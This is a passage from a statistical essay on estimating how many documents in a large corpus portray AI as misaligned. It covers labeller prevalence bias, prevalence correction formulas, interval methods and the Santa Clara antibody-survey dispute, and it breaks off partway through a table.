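Borderline documents are probably the main difficulty in labelling documents about misaligned AI as well. Labellers are more likely to make mistakes on a film review that mentions a robot villain in one sentence, or an opinion piece about whether chatbots can be trusted, than on a recipe. If one unflagged document in 1,000 is borderline in this way, the labelling instructions alone could change the estimated number of documents the classifier missed from 10,000 to more than 100,000.

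### Why people miss rare targets

Labellers also miss documents of the rare kind. Psychologists have found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, in tasks such as airport baggage screening and radiology. They call this the prevalence effect. People who seldom see a target become more inclined to answer "no".

The best recent evidence on labelling comes from Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026). *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* starts with data from an earlier experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous ("blast" cells) or not. Hospital specialists had already supplied the correct labels. The students knew what share of each block of images was cancerous, and they received feedback only during practice. When 10% of the images were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells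 on average.

Taking the majority answer of seven students slightly raised the miss rate. Majority voting helps only if each voter is right more often than not. If every student independently caught 48.9% of the targets, a majority of seven would catch only about 47.6%. When labellers tend to make the same mistake, adding more of them makes the majority answer wrong more consistently.

Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, an app where people compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. In the images that needed labels, 20% of the cells were cancerous. A third of the images each person saw came from a separate set with known answers, and people received feedback on those. The researchers set the share of cancerous cells in the feedback set to either 20% or 50%. They also asked some people for a yes or no answer and others for a probability.

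When cancerous cells made up 20% of the feedback set, individuals missed about 35–40% of them and wrongly accepted 10–15% of other cells. With balanced feedback, they missed fewer and wrongly accepted more, which made the two error rates more even. Pooling nine yes-or-no answers per image under the 20% feedback still missed about 28% of cancerous cells. The best result under the same feedback came from correcting each person's probabilities, averaging them, and then correcting the averages with a curve fitted to images with known answers. This method missed about 9% of cancerous cells and wrongly accepted about 3% of the others. The gain came from correcting the averages, as correcting each person's answers on its own raised individual miss rates to around 60%.

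These results don't transfer directly to an audit of web text. Most of the labellers were students or app users, the task was visual, and a careful reader of a whole story may do much better. But members make up 15% of the constructed classifier's flagged documents, which is within the range that Epping and colleagues studied. They make up 0.01% of the unflagged documents, a thousand times lower than in the study's rarest condition, so the prevalence effect could be much stronger there.

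The effect on an audit depends on which members the labellers miss. If they miss half of the members in both samples, the estimated prevalence halves but the estimated recall stays the same, because the error cancels in the ratio. If they recognise half of the members among the flagged documents but only a fifth of those among the unflagged, they will estimate that the classifier caught 45,000 members and missed 2,000, which gives a recall of 96% instead of 90%. This error makes the classifier look better than it is, whereas wrongly accepting documents makes it look worse.

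### Language models as auditors

A language model can label far more documents than people can. Dobi and colleagues reported in an earlier version of their paper that Pinterest's system processes over a million items a day. On a test set labelled by experts, its accuracy was within about 3.2% of human reviewers' and its F1 score within about 0.5%. These figures suggest that the model is roughly as good as the reviewers on that set, but they are far too coarse to show whether its false-positive rate on ordinary content is 0.1% or 0.01%. At low prevalence, the prevalence estimate depends on that difference.

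Dobi and colleagues adjust the model's instructions mainly to reduce false positives, while keeping recall above a set level. They warn that test sets gathered for convenience give inaccurate error rates for a labeller, so they measure those rates on random subsamples of the same daily sample.

When a condition is rare, a labeller with low specificity makes a diagnostic model's sensitivity look lower than it is, according to *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025), a study of radiology labels. One of its examples is a labeller with 95% specificity at 10% prevalence. If that labeller catches every real case, 1,000 patients yield 100 true positives and 45 false ones. Measured against those labels, a diagnostic model that catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 10% of healthy patients would appear to catch only 65%.

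A labeller, like a classifier, can get the total right while mislabelling many documents. According to *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), the language model Zephyr correctly estimated that 43.0% of a set of tweets were hateful, although it missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 23.9% of the others. Researchers using a language model as an auditor need to check its error rates on members and non-members of the class separately.

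Auditors should be careful about giving a model many documents at once to save money. *Judged in Company* (2026) reports that a model's verdict on one item depends on the rest of its batch. An auditor who labels flagged and unflagged documents in separate batches could therefore judge them by different standards.

### Checking the labels

The easiest way to remove phantom members is to have a careful expert read every document that a labeller accepts. In the constructed audit, the expert would read about 153 documents from the flagged sample and about three from the unflagged sample, compared with 4,000 original labels. This second reading is the most valuable in the audit, because one wrong acceptance among the unflagged documents adds 33,000 to the estimate.

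Double labelling helps with both kinds of error if the researchers send every document that *either* labeller accepts to the expert. If two labellers each catch 80% of members and make their mistakes independently, together they would catch 96%. The number of wrongly accepted documents would at most double, and the expert would reject most of them. Requiring both labellers to accept a document would remove many of the wrongly accepted documents without an expert, but it would catch only 64% of members.

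Labellers rarely make independent mistakes, because the same documents are hard for everyone, and an expert can make the same mistakes too. But the unflagged sample contains so few accepted documents that researchers can publish all of them. Readers who would judge some of them differently can then recount.

The expert sees only documents that at least one labeller accepted, so this check cannot catch members that both labellers missed. Researchers can measure such misses by mixing known members into the unflagged sample without telling the labellers, then counting how many they find. This also makes members less rare in the sample, which should weaken the prevalence effect. Epping and colleagues recommend keeping the documents used for feedback separate from those used for measurement, so that labellers can train on a balanced mix while the measurement keeps the natural one. Balanced feedback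 makes labellers accept more non-members, which would badly distort the estimate from the unflagged sample unless an expert rejected them.

A language model can make this arrangement much more powerful. Suppose a model labels one million random unflagged documents from the imaginary corpus, catches every member and wrongly accepts one non-member in 1,000. It would accept about 1,100 documents, and an expert could read these to identify the 100 or so real members. That would put the number of missed documents between about 8,100 and 12,100, a far narrower range than 3,000 human labels could give.

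This depends on the model's own recall, which, for the reasons above, researchers can't estimate from a test set of easily found examples. The risk is greatest if the model resembles the classifier, for instance because the developers trained the classifier on the model's labels. Both might then miss the same documents, and the expert would never see them.

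## Adjusted classify and count: correcting a total with measured error rates

An audit deals with false alarms by having people read some of the flagged documents. A researcher who already knows the classifier's error rates can correct the raw count with arithmetic alone. The raw positive rate is p = FPR + (Se − FPR)·θ, so subtracting the false-positive floor and dividing by the slope gives the prevalence:

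θ = (p − FPR) / (Se − FPR)

In the constructed example, the classifier flags 589,500 of 100 million documents. Subtracting the floor of 500,000 leaves 89,500, and dividing by the slope of 0.895 gives 100,000 members, which matches the true prevalence of 0.1%. The floor is slightly larger than the actual number of false alarms, 499,500, because it is calculated as if every document were a non-member. Dividing by 0.895 instead of the sensitivity of 0.9 corrects for this.

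Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is, and gave the correction that epidemiologists now name after them. Forman derived the same formula for text classifiers in 2005. He estimated the two error rates by cross-validation, splitting the labelled documents into parts and testing each part with a classifier trained on the others. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, studied the formula as a way to correct the verdicts of language models that grade other models' answers.

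### What the correction assumes

The formula gives the right answer only if the sensitivity and false-positive rate in it match the classifier's rates in the corpus. Researchers measure these rates on labelled documents that the classifier did not train on (the validation set). They therefore assume that the classifier flags the same share of members in the corpus as in the validation set, and the same share of non-members. The proportion of members can still differ greatly between the two collections.

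Under prior probability shift, a classifier has the same sensitivity and false-positive rate on the corpus as on the validation set. Tasche (2017), in *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift*, defines this shift as a change in which the distribution of features within each class stays the same. Any set of possible documents is therefore as probable among class members in the corpus as among class members in the validation set, and likewise for non-members. The documents that the classifier flags are one such set, whose probability is the sensitivity among members and the false-positive rate among non-members.

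A validation set could contain 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members even though the corpus has 999 non-members for each member. The rates measured on it would still apply to the corpus if its members were a random sample of the corpus's members and its non-members a random sample of the corpus's non-members. They would not apply if the researcher took the non-members from an AI forum, where the classifier probably raises more false alarms than it does on recipes and sports reports.

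Precision measured on a validation set doesn't carry over to the corpus, even under prior probability shift, because precision depends on the mix of classes. Multiplying the constructed classifier's 589,500 flags by its 99.4% precision on the balanced validation set would give about 586,000 members, nearly six times the true number. Researchers can safely use precision only if they measure it on a random sample of the corpus's flagged documents, as in an audit.

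Researchers can check this assumption by comparing classifiers. Tasche points out that under prior probability shift, the formula should give the same prevalence with any classifier that separates the classes at all. If two classifiers give clearly different corrected estimates for the same corpus, the assumption may be wrong, but researchers would first need to rule out poorly measured error rates. Agreement is weaker evidence, since two classifiers trained on the same examples may misclassify the same documents.

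### Negative estimates

When the category is rare, the correction subtracts two nearly equal numbers, and small errors in either one can be larger than the result. In the constructed example, the subtraction is 0.5895% minus 0.5%. Using a false-positive rate of 0.4% instead of 0.5% would give a corrected prevalence of 0.21%, about double the true 0.1%. Using 0.6% would give −0.01%, an impossible estimate of about −12,000 documents. Errors in sensitivity matter much less here. Using 99% instead of 90% would lower the estimate only from 0.1% to 0.091%.

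An estimate below zero or above one suggests a problem with the correction's inputs or assumptions. Ausvet's *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing*, an online calculator for this correction, treats such a result as inconsistent with the sensitivity and specificity the user entered. Tasche lists three possible causes: the change between the validation set and the corpus may not be a prior probability shift, the measured error rates may be inaccurate, or the classifier's scores may be unreliable because it learned from too little data.

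Chance alone can often make the estimate negative. Suppose the researcher knows the sensitivity exactly and measures the false-positive rate on 2,000 labelled non-members. The constructed classifier wrongly flags 10 of them on average. If it happens to flag 12 or more, which would occur about 30% of the time, the measured false-positive rate is at least 0.6%. That is higher than the raw rate for the whole corpus, so the estimate is negative.

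Forman clips such results to the range from zero to the total number of documents. Clipping always brings a negative estimate closer to the truth, because no true prevalence is negative. But it also raises the average estimate, because it shrinks the largest underestimates and leaves the overestimates as they were. With 2,000 labelled non-members, the unclipped estimates would average almost exactly 0.1% over many repetitions, and the clipped ones about 0.13%. If the imaginary corpus had no members, the clipped estimates would still average about 0.07%, or 70,000 documents.

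The bias from clipping matters most when researchers combine results. If they estimated the prevalence in ten corpora that contained no documents of the rare kind, each with its own labelled sample, the average of the unclipped estimates would be close to zero, but the average of the clipped ones would be close to 0.07%. They should therefore publish the unclipped figure, even if it is negative, and clip only after any averaging.

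### Classifiers that barely separate the classes

If a classifier flags members and non-members at the same rate, the denominator, Se − FPR, is zero and the formula is undefined, because the number of flags would be the same at any prevalence. If the two rates are close, dividing by their small difference magnifies every error in the numerator.

Suppose a weak classifier flags 30% of members and 20% of non-members, and 10% of documents are members. The raw rate is 21%, and the formula correctly returns (21 − 20) / (30 − 20) = 10%. If the false-positive rate were measured as 19%, the estimate would be 18%, and if it were measured as 21%, the estimate would be zero.

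*Continuous Sweep for Binary Quantification Learning* (Kloos, Karch and colleagues, 2023) gives the variance of the corrected estimate (the square of its standard error), when the error rates are known exactly, as the variance of the raw rate divided by (Se − FPR)². The correction removes the bias but therefore divides the chance error by Se − FPR, which increases it. This increase hardly matters in a corpus of 100 million documents. The constructed classifier's chance error rises from 0.0007 to 0.0008 percentage points, and even the weak classifier's would be only about 0.04 percentage points.

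In practice, researchers have to estimate the error rates. Chen and colleagues give a variance formula with a second term that depends on the size of the labelled sample, not the size of the corpus. For a web-scale corpus, nearly all the uncertainty comes from this term.

### Choosing a threshold

Researchers can reduce the correction by raising the classifier's score threshold. Suppose that doing so lowers the constructed classifier's sensitivity from 90% to 60% and its false-positive rate from 0.5% to 0.02%. It then misses four times as many members but produces only a twenty-fifth as many false positives. The last two rows show the corrected estimates when the measured false-positive rate is wrong by a fifth.

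| | Original threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 60% |
| False-positive rate | 0.5% | 0.02% |
| Flagged documents | 589,500 | 79,980 |
| Raw positive rate | 0.59% | 0.08% |
| Precision | 15% | 75% |
| Estimate with correct error rates | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Estimate if measured FPR is a fifth too high | −0.01% | 0.093% |
| Estimate if measured FPR is a fifth too low | 0.21% | 0.107% |

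At the strict setting, the raw rate is already within 20% of the true prevalence, and an error in the false-positive rate changes the result far less.

A false-positive rate of 0.02% is harder to measure to within a fifth of its value, though. On 2,000 labelled non-members, the strict classifier would usually raise no false alarms. Even so, the typical chance error in the corrected estimate would be about 0.05 percentage points, compared with 0.18 at the original threshold. For a rare category, this error is roughly proportional to √FPR / Se, so a stricter threshold reduces it as long as sensitivity falls by a smaller factor than √FPR. Here sensitivity falls by a third and √FPR by four-fifths.

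The drawback is that the estimate depends more on documents the classifier never flags. At the strict threshold, the researcher infers 40,000 of the 100,000 members from the measured sensitivity of 60%. If that measurement came from easily found examples and the true sensitivity was 50%, the estimate would be too low, at 0.083%.

Forman proposed several rules for choosing the threshold from labelled data, without knowing the prevalence. Among them, Max uses the threshold where Se − FPR is largest, which keeps the denominator away from zero. T50 uses the threshold where the sensitivity is 50%, and X uses the threshold where the miss rate equals the false-positive rate.

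These rules give very different results for rare categories. Max would choose the original threshold, where the gap between sensitivity and false-positive rate is 89.5 points, over the strict one, where it is 60, although the strict one gives a much better estimate. Max gives a point of each rate equal weight, which makes sense only when the classes are of similar size. X would be worse, because the constructed classifier misses 10% of members and wrongly flags only 0.5% of non-members, so making the two rates equal would raise the false-positive rate even further. T50 would choose a threshold a little stricter than the strict one, which suits a rare category well.

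### Median sweep and continuous sweep

Any single threshold may happen to have badly measured error rates. Forman's median sweep reduces the risk by using many thresholds:

1. Take the classifier's score for each document in the collection and use each score in turn as a threshold.
2. At each threshold, calculate the raw positive rate in the collection, and the sensitivity and false-positive rate in the labelled data.
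3. Apply the correction formula, which gives one estimate of the prevalence per threshold.
4. Discard the estimates from thresholds at which Se − FPR is one-quarter or less.
5. Report the median of the remaining estimates.

A patent on such a procedure, *Computing a Count of Cases in a Class*, adds a step that discards counts below a preset minimum or above a preset maximum. For a rare category, this step could bias the estimate upward, as clipping does, because a minimum of zero removes only estimates that are too low.

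Kloos and colleagues criticise the cut-off of one-quarter as arbitrary, and note that median sweep is hard to analyse mathematically because it takes a median and its error rates change in steps from one threshold to the next. Their alternative, continuous sweep, fits a smooth curve, such as a normal distribution, to the scores of the labelled members and another to those of the labelled non-members. The curves give a sensitivity and a false-positive rate at every threshold. The method then finds the lowest and highest thresholds at which Se − FPR equals the cut-off, and averages the corrected estimates at all thresholds between them. This average is the area under the graph of these estimates divided by the width of the interval.

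Because the method uses an average, Kloos and colleagues could prove that it is unbiased if the two score distributions are known. They also derived a formula for its variance, and they choose the cut-off that minimizes it. A low cut-off includes more thresholds, but some of them are less reliable. On one set of product reviews, the best cut-off was 0.40.

They compared the methods in three simulations, in which 30%, 50% or 90% of the test items were members:

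- With known normal score distributions, continuous sweep with the optimised cut-off had a smaller error than median sweep in all 54 situations.
- When they estimated the distributions from labelled data, the optimised version was the best of the correction methods in 211 of 324 situations. In the rest, continuous sweep with the old cut-off was best.
- When the scores followed a skewed distribution, continuous sweep stayed ahead if it used skewed curves. With ordinary normal curves, it fell behind median sweep as the skew increased.

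They also tested the methods on the product reviews from the LeQua 2022 competition, with 5,000 test sets of 250 reviews each. The average error was 2.56 percentage points for continuous sweep and 2.94 for median sweep. Two methods that use the classifier's scores directly did slightly better. DyS, which finds the mixture of member and non-member scores that best matches the unlabelled reviews, had an average error of 2.51 points. SLD, which repeatedly adjusts the classifier's probabilities to the latest estimate of the prevalence, had an average error of 2.31 points. Its advantage over continuous sweep was largest when the true prevalence was near 0% or 100%.

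Other comparisons have given mixed results for median sweep. According to Kloos and colleagues, it performed best among the methods that correct a raw count in a study of 24 methods by Schumacher and colleagues. It performed worse than most methods in the textbook by Esuli and colleagues, but Kloos and colleagues say the software used for that comparison had a bug in its median sweep code.

These tests provide little evidence about a category that makes up 0.1% of a corpus. An average error of 2.5 percentage points is 25 times that prevalence, and most random sets of 250 documents would contain no members of it.

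Median sweep also has a weakness with rare categories. Its thresholds are the documents' own scores, and nearly all the documents are non-members, so the false-positive rates at those thresholds are spread roughly evenly from 0% to 100%. Only about one threshold in 200 would have a false-positive rate of 0.5% or less, and many of the others would pass the one-quarter rule with rates such as 30%. A rate of 30% measured on 2,000 non-members would typically be wrong by a percentage point, which is ten times the prevalence. Taking the median wouldn't remove these errors, because all the estimates rely on the same labelled documents and tend to be wrong in the same direction.

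Continuous sweep avoids some of this because it averages over the range of scores rather than over documents. But a rare category needs thresholds far into the upper tail of the non-members' scores, where a fitted curve rests on very few examples. A curve that gives a false-positive rate of 0.1% where the true rate is 0.02% would look fine on a graph but ruin the estimate. For estimating how much text portrays AI as misaligned, a single strict threshold seems safer, with its false-positive rate measured on as many non-members as possible.

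### Can special training replace the correction?

The correction formula has performed inconsistently, even in experiments designed to satisfy its assumption. Tasche (2016), in *Does quantification without adjustments work?*, cites studies with good, poor and mixed results, and says the likely reasons for the failures are training sets with very few examples of one class and inaccurate estimates of the error rates. Some researchers therefore proposed training a classifier so that its raw count would be right without correction.

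Esuli, Sebastiani and Abbasi suggested this in 2010. Milli and colleagues later trained decision trees this way but found that correcting their counts still worked better. In 2015, Barranquero and colleagues, and Esuli and Sebastiani, each reported that their uncorrected counts were at least as accurate as corrected ones.

Tasche analysed the proposal by Barranquero and colleagues, who explicitly assumed prior probability shift. They trained classifiers to maximise the Q-measure, which combines sensitivity with how closely the number of flagged items matches the number of members in the training set. A parameter, β, sets the weight given to matching the counts.

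His main objection is that under prior probability shift, every classifier's raw count is right at only one prevalence, its balance point. Training can move this point but can't make the count right at every prevalence.

Tasche also worked out which classifiers are best for uncorrected counting. The error of an uncorrected count cannot exceed the larger of the false-positive rate and the miss rate. The classifier with the smallest worst-case error is the one whose two rates are equal, and its count is exact only when half the items are members. A researcher who expects the corpus to have the same prevalence as the training set should instead use the classifier that flags the correct number of training items.

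He then repeated the experiment in a simple mathematical model where he could calculate every quantity. Members' scores are normally distributed with mean 2 and non-members' scores with mean 0, both with standard deviation 1, and 25% of the training items are members. With β = 2, the Q-measure selects the classifier that flags exactly 25% of the training items. With β = 1, it selects one that flags too many even on the training set, because the gain in sensitivity outweighs the penalty for a wrong total. The errors of the β = 1 classifier were close to those of the worst-case classifier, which would flag 33% of the training items in this model.

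The classifier selected with β = 2 catches about 74% of members and wrongly flags about 8.7% of non-members. In a corpus where only 0.1% of documents belong to the category, it would flag about 8.8% of all documents.

Tasche concludes that uncorrected counting can work if the classifier flags the right number of training items and the prevalence in the new data is the same as in the training data, or nearly so. He considers the potential uses of uncorrected counting "rather limited".

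His analysis doesn't cover the case of Esuli and Sebastiani, because they didn't state what kind of change they assumed between training and test data. They also tested on natural collections of text, where the documents within each class may change as well as the prevalence. The correction formula isn't exact under those conditions either, so a well-trained classifier could sometimes give a better estimate without it.

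That possibility is little help with rare categories. Training a classifier to produce the right total would require a labelled collection with the same prevalence as the corpus, and a researcher would already need to know the prevalence to build one.

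## How uncertain error rates limit what can be claimed

The correction formula returns the true prevalence only if its error rates are right, and researchers estimate those rates from fairly small labelled samples. Suppose labellers collect 2,000 documents outside the category, and the example classifier flags 10 of them. The measured false-positive rate is 0.5%, which happens to equal the true rate. But other true rates could easily have produced 10 false positives too, and the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24% to 0.92%.

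Chance error in the raw rate of 0.59% is negligible compared with the uncertainty in the false-positive rate. With a false-positive rate of 0.24%, the formula gives a prevalence of 0.39%. With 0.92%, it gives −0.37%, which is impossible, so the lowest prevalence that fits is zero. The researcher can say only that the corpus contains between 0 and 390,000 documents that portray AI as misaligned. Running the classifier over ten more corpora of the same kind wouldn't narrow this range, because the range depends on labeled documents and the extra ones would be unlabeled.

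### The smallest prevalence that can be told from zero

In a corpus with no members, the raw positive rate equals the classifier's true false-positive rate. The corrected estimate would be exactly zero if the researcher had measured that rate without error. Any measurement error carries over into the estimate, divided by Se − FPR. With n labelled non-members, the standard error of the measured rate is

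SE(FPR) = √[FPR(1 − FPR) / n]

For n = 2,000 this is 0.158 percentage points, and dividing by 0.895 gives a standard error of 0.176 points for the corrected estimate.

A normally distributed estimate lands more than 1.645 standard errors above its average 5% of the time. A researcher who wants to report members in an empty corpus no more than one time in 20 must therefore disregard any corrected estimate below

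1.645 × SE(FPR) / (Se − FPR)

For the constructed classifier, this detection limit is 0.29%, nearly three times the true prevalence. If a corpus had a prevalence of exactly 0.29%, the estimate would exceed the limit only half the time. For the researcher to detect members 95% of the time, the prevalence would have to be about 0.58%.

The table shows how the limit falls with more labelled non-members and with the strict threshold, which lowers sensitivity to 60% and the false-positive rate to 0.02%.

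| Labelled non-members | Limit at the original threshold | Limit at the strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.29% | formula unreliable |
| 10,000 | 0.13% | 0.04% |
| 20,000 | 0.09% | 0.03% |
| 100,000 | 0.04% | 0.01% |

The limit is proportional to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many labels. At the original threshold, lowering it to 0.1% takes about 17,000 labeled non-members.

The formula is unreliable in the first row of the last column because the strict classifier raises only 0.4 false alarms on average among 2,000 non-members. About two-thirds of samples of this size contain none. By the rule of three, a sample with no false alarms still allows a false-positive rate of up to 0.15%. That is above the strict classifier's raw rate of 0.08%, so all of its flags could be false. The researcher would need about 3,750 non-members with no false alarms to rule this out.

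Whether a researcher can exclude a prevalence of zero depends only on whether the raw rate is above the upper limit for the false-positive rate, not on the classifier's sensitivity.

The documents used to measure the false-positive rate must also all be non-members. Researchers can collect them by labelling random documents and removing the members. On average, a random 2,000 documents from the imaginary corpus contain two members, of which the classifier flags 1.8. If the labellers miss both members, those flags count as false alarms, the measured false-positive rate rises to 0.59%, and the corrected prevalence falls to zero.

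### Four ways to build an interval

Putting the ends of one interval into the formula is crude and ignores uncertainty in the sensitivity. According to *Adjusting COVID-19 seroprevalence survey results*, a paper on an antibody survey in New York State, a full Bayesian analysis gives a narrower and more realistic interval than this method. For the comparison below, suppose the researcher also measured sensitivity on 200 members, of which the classifier flagged 180.

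**The delta method** works out how far the estimate moves when each input changes slightly, then combines the inputs' standard errors:

SE(θ) = √[SE(p)² + (1 − θ)²·SE(FPR)² + θ²·SE(Se)²] / (Se − FPR)

In the constructed example, the raw rate contributes 0.0009 percentage points to the standard error, the sensitivity 0.0024 and the false-positive rate 0.176. The sensitivity contributes little because the formula multiplies its error by θ, which is very small. The interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which gives −0.25% to 0.45%.

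The delta method's interval is symmetrical, so near zero it can extend into negative prevalences. If the labelled non-members contain no false alarms, the method also sets SE(FPR) to zero and treats the classifier as perfect on non-members. This would happen with the typical sample of 2,000 at the strict threshold, giving an estimate of 0.133% with an interval of 0.12% to 0.15%, which excludes the true 0.1%.

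The Lang–Reiczigel interval fixes this by adding one imaginary flagged document and one imaginary unflagged document to each labelled group, so the false-positive rate becomes 11/2,002 and the sensitivity 181/202. The researcher then uses these adjusted rates to calculate the corrected estimate and its delta-method standard error, shifts the centre slightly to reduce bias, and cuts the interval off at 0 and 1. If there were no false alarms in 2,000 documents, the adjusted false-positive rate would be 1/2,002 instead of zero, so the interval would stay wide.

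**The bootstrap** imitates repeating the whole study. A computer draws 2,000 documents at random from the 2,000 labelled non-members, putting each back after drawing it, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It does the same with the 200 members, calculates the corrected estimate from the new rates, and repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of the estimates form the interval. The interval need not be symmetrical, but researchers still have to handle negative estimates, usually by setting them to zero. The bootstrap also shares the delta method's worst fault, because if the original sample has no false alarms, no redrawn sample will have any either.

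A Bayesian model treats the prevalence and both error rates as unknown and gives each a prior, a probability distribution that describes which values were plausible before seeing the data. Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, use three binomial distributions. The first describes the number of positives in the survey, where each document is positive with probability Se·θ + FPR·(1 − θ). The other two describe the results on known members and known non-members. Uniform priors make every value between 0 and 1 equally plausible. A computer draws many combinations of the three unknowns, in proportion to their probability given the data and priors. The prevalences in these draws give the posterior distribution, and its middle 95% is the central interval. No draw has a negative prevalence, because the prior excludes negative values.

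Here are the results for both thresholds:

| Method | Original threshold, 10 false alarms in 2,000 | Strict threshold, none in 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Delta method | −0.25% to 0.45% | 0.12% to 0.15% |
| Lang–Reiczigel | 0 to 0.41% | 0 to 0.21% |
| Bootstrap | −0.29% to 0.43% | 0.12% to 0.15% |
| Bayesian, uniform priors | 0.01% to 0.37% | 0.01% to 0.14% |

A central 95% Bayesian interval leaves out 2.5% of the distribution at each end, so its lower end can't reach zero even if zero fits the data well. Gelman and Carpenter therefore prefer the shortest interval that contains 95% of the distribution. At the original threshold, that interval runs from 0 to 0.34%.

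The posterior median can also mislead. In the constructed example it is about 0.15%. If the corpus had no members and the labelled samples were the same, the median would still be about 0.1%, because the model allows only positive values. A researcher who published only that median would report 100,000 members in a corpus that has none.

*Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity* (2020) gives an exact method for building intervals without Bayesian priors when both error rates are estimates. Gelman and Carpenter describe the method as finding every combination of prevalence, sensitivity and specificity that a statistical test would not reject.

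### The Santa Clara antibody survey

A well-documented dispute over these uncertainties concerns a disease survey. On 3 and 4 April 2020, a Stanford University team tested 3,330 residents of Santa Clara County, California, for antibodies to the virus that causes COVID-19. They recruited people through Facebook advertisements. Fifty tested positive, a raw rate of 1.5%.

*COVID-19 Antibody Seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California* (Bendavid, Mulaney et al., 2020) estimated that between 2.49% and 4.16% of residents had antibodies. That implied 48,000 to 81,000 infections, 50 to 85 times the number of confirmed cases. It also implied an infection fatality rate of 0.12% to 0.2%, lower than the earlier estimates of 0.5% to 1% from areas with outbreaks.

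The test's false-positive rate was estimated from 401 blood samples that should have contained no antibodies. The manufacturer had tested 371 samples from before the epidemic and reported two false positives, and the Stanford team tested 30 more and found none. Two in 401 is 0.5%, which would produce about 17 false positives among 3,330 people. But the 95% interval that Bendavid and colleagues gave for specificity, 98.3% to 99.9%, allows a false-positive rate of 1.7%, which would produce 57, so all 50 positives could have been false.

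Their estimates were nevertheless well above the raw rate, because they weighted the sample to match the county's sex, ethnicity and postcode mix before correcting for the test's errors. Positive results were more common in groups that the sample under-represented, so weighting raised the rate to 2.81%. They warned that their estimate would fall below 1%, with an interval that included zero, if the specificity was below 97.9%. Without weighting, a specificity of 98.5% would be low enough for every positive to be false.

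The team's published intervals don't reflect this. With the pooled test data, they estimated 2.75%, with an interval of 2.01% to 3.49%, or 0.74 points either side. The uncertainty in a false-positive rate measured on 401 samples by itself gives a margin of about 0.8 points. Gelman and Carpenter say that the team applied the delta method incorrectly, and that the method is unreliable when samples are small and probabilities are close to 0 or 1.

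The delta method, applied correctly to the unweighted counts, gives 1.2%, with an interval from 0.2% to 2.1%. Testing all 1.9 million residents would have reduced the standard error only from 0.49 to 0.42 percentage points, because most of the uncertainty came from the 401 blood samples. The same limit applies to a training corpus, where the classifier already reads every document.

Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, told The Stanford Daily that a false-positive rate of 1.5% would produce 50 positives by chance. He said the true prevalence was obviously not zero, "but the data are consistent with zero." A Johns Hopkins University review concluded that the data did not support the claim of 50 to 85 undetected infections per known case. *Estimating COVID-19 Antibody Seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California* (Bennett and Steyvers, 2020) also estimated the prevalence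 and the error rates together and arrived at lower figures.

The Stanford team published a revision later that month. They now had results from 3,324 known negative blood samples, of which 16 were false positives, a rate that was again about 0.5%. They also replaced the delta method with a bootstrap. The unweighted estimate was now 1.2%, with an interval from 0.7% to 1.8%, and the weighted estimate was 2.8%, with an interval from 1.3% to 4.7%. The journal version, *COVID-19 antibody seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California* (2021), gives almost the same results.

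The revision narrowed the interval for the false-positive rate by pooling 13 separate sets of blood samples as if the test had the same rate in all of them. *Sensitivity and specificity in coronavirus testing* (Gelman and Vehtari, 2022) lists counts that make that doubtful. One set had no false positives in 1,102 samples and another had none in 500, but a third had two in 31 and a fourth had four in 150. All 16 false positives came from six sets with 912 samples between them, a rate of 1.75%. Those six sets were picked out in hindsight, but if the survey's blood samples behaved like them, every positive could have been false.

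Gelman and Carpenter modelled this by letting the error rates differ between studies. They assumed that the specificities of the 13 studies and of the Santa Clara survey itself came from a common distribution, and likewise the sensitivities. The spread of each distribution needs its own prior, which expresses how much laboratories are likely to differ. The results depend heavily on it:

| Analysis | Treatment of the error rates | 95% interval for prevalence |
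|---|---|---|
| Gelman and Carpenter, first data | Pooled, 2 false positives in 401 | 0 to 1.8% |
| Stanford revision, unweighted | Pooled, 16 in 3,324 | 0.7% to 1.8% |
| Gelman's blog post | Pooled, 16 in 3,324 | 0.7% to 1.9% |
| Gelman and Carpenter | Varying by study, weak prior | 0 to 16% |
| Gelman and Carpenter | Varying by study, stronger prior | 0.1% to 2.1% |

Gelman's (2020) blog post *Simple Bayesian analysis inference of coronavirus infection rate from the Stanford study* gives nearly the same interval as the revision when it makes the same pooling assumption. The remaining disagreement was therefore about whether to pool, and had little to do with Bayesian methods or the bootstrap. Gelman and Carpenter also cite a non-Bayesian analysis by Will Fithian, who found the 13 sets incompatible with a constant specificity and could not reject a prevalence of zero once he let the specificity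 vary.

The upper end of 16% looks far too high for a survey with 1.5% positives. Only three studies had measured the test's sensitivity, too few to show how much it varies, so the model with the weak prior did not rule out that the test missed more than 90% of infections. Gelman and Carpenter considered this unrealistic and chose a stronger prior, under which a new laboratory's sensitivity would probably be between 78% and 87%. They acknowledge that the result depends on this choice, but argue that the Stanford team had made a stronger assumption without stating it, since pooling treats the error rates as constant.

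The lower end of the interval is also unstable. Gelman and Vehtari reran the first model in the table and got 0.09% to 1.84% instead of 0 to 1.8%. *Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test* (2020) reports a posterior with a second peak at zero for the same survey, which a symmetric delta-method interval cannot represent.

Gelman and Carpenter conclude that the survey's data fit both an infection rate near zero and the Stanford team's original claims. Because the test's false-positive rate was poorly known, its 50 positives could not show whether infections were far more common than confirmed cases.

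### What each kind of claim needs

Some claims about a corpus need far fewer labels than others. The next table uses the constructed classifier, which flagged 180 of 200 members. For comparisons, it also uses the second imaginary corpus, which also has 100 million documents and has a prevalence of 0.3%.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What the constructed example supports |
|---|---|---|
| At most X% | Raw rate and a lower limit on sensitivity | At most 0.69%, or 0.15% at the strict threshold |
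| At least X% | Labels on random flagged documents | At least 0.077%, from 1,000 labels |
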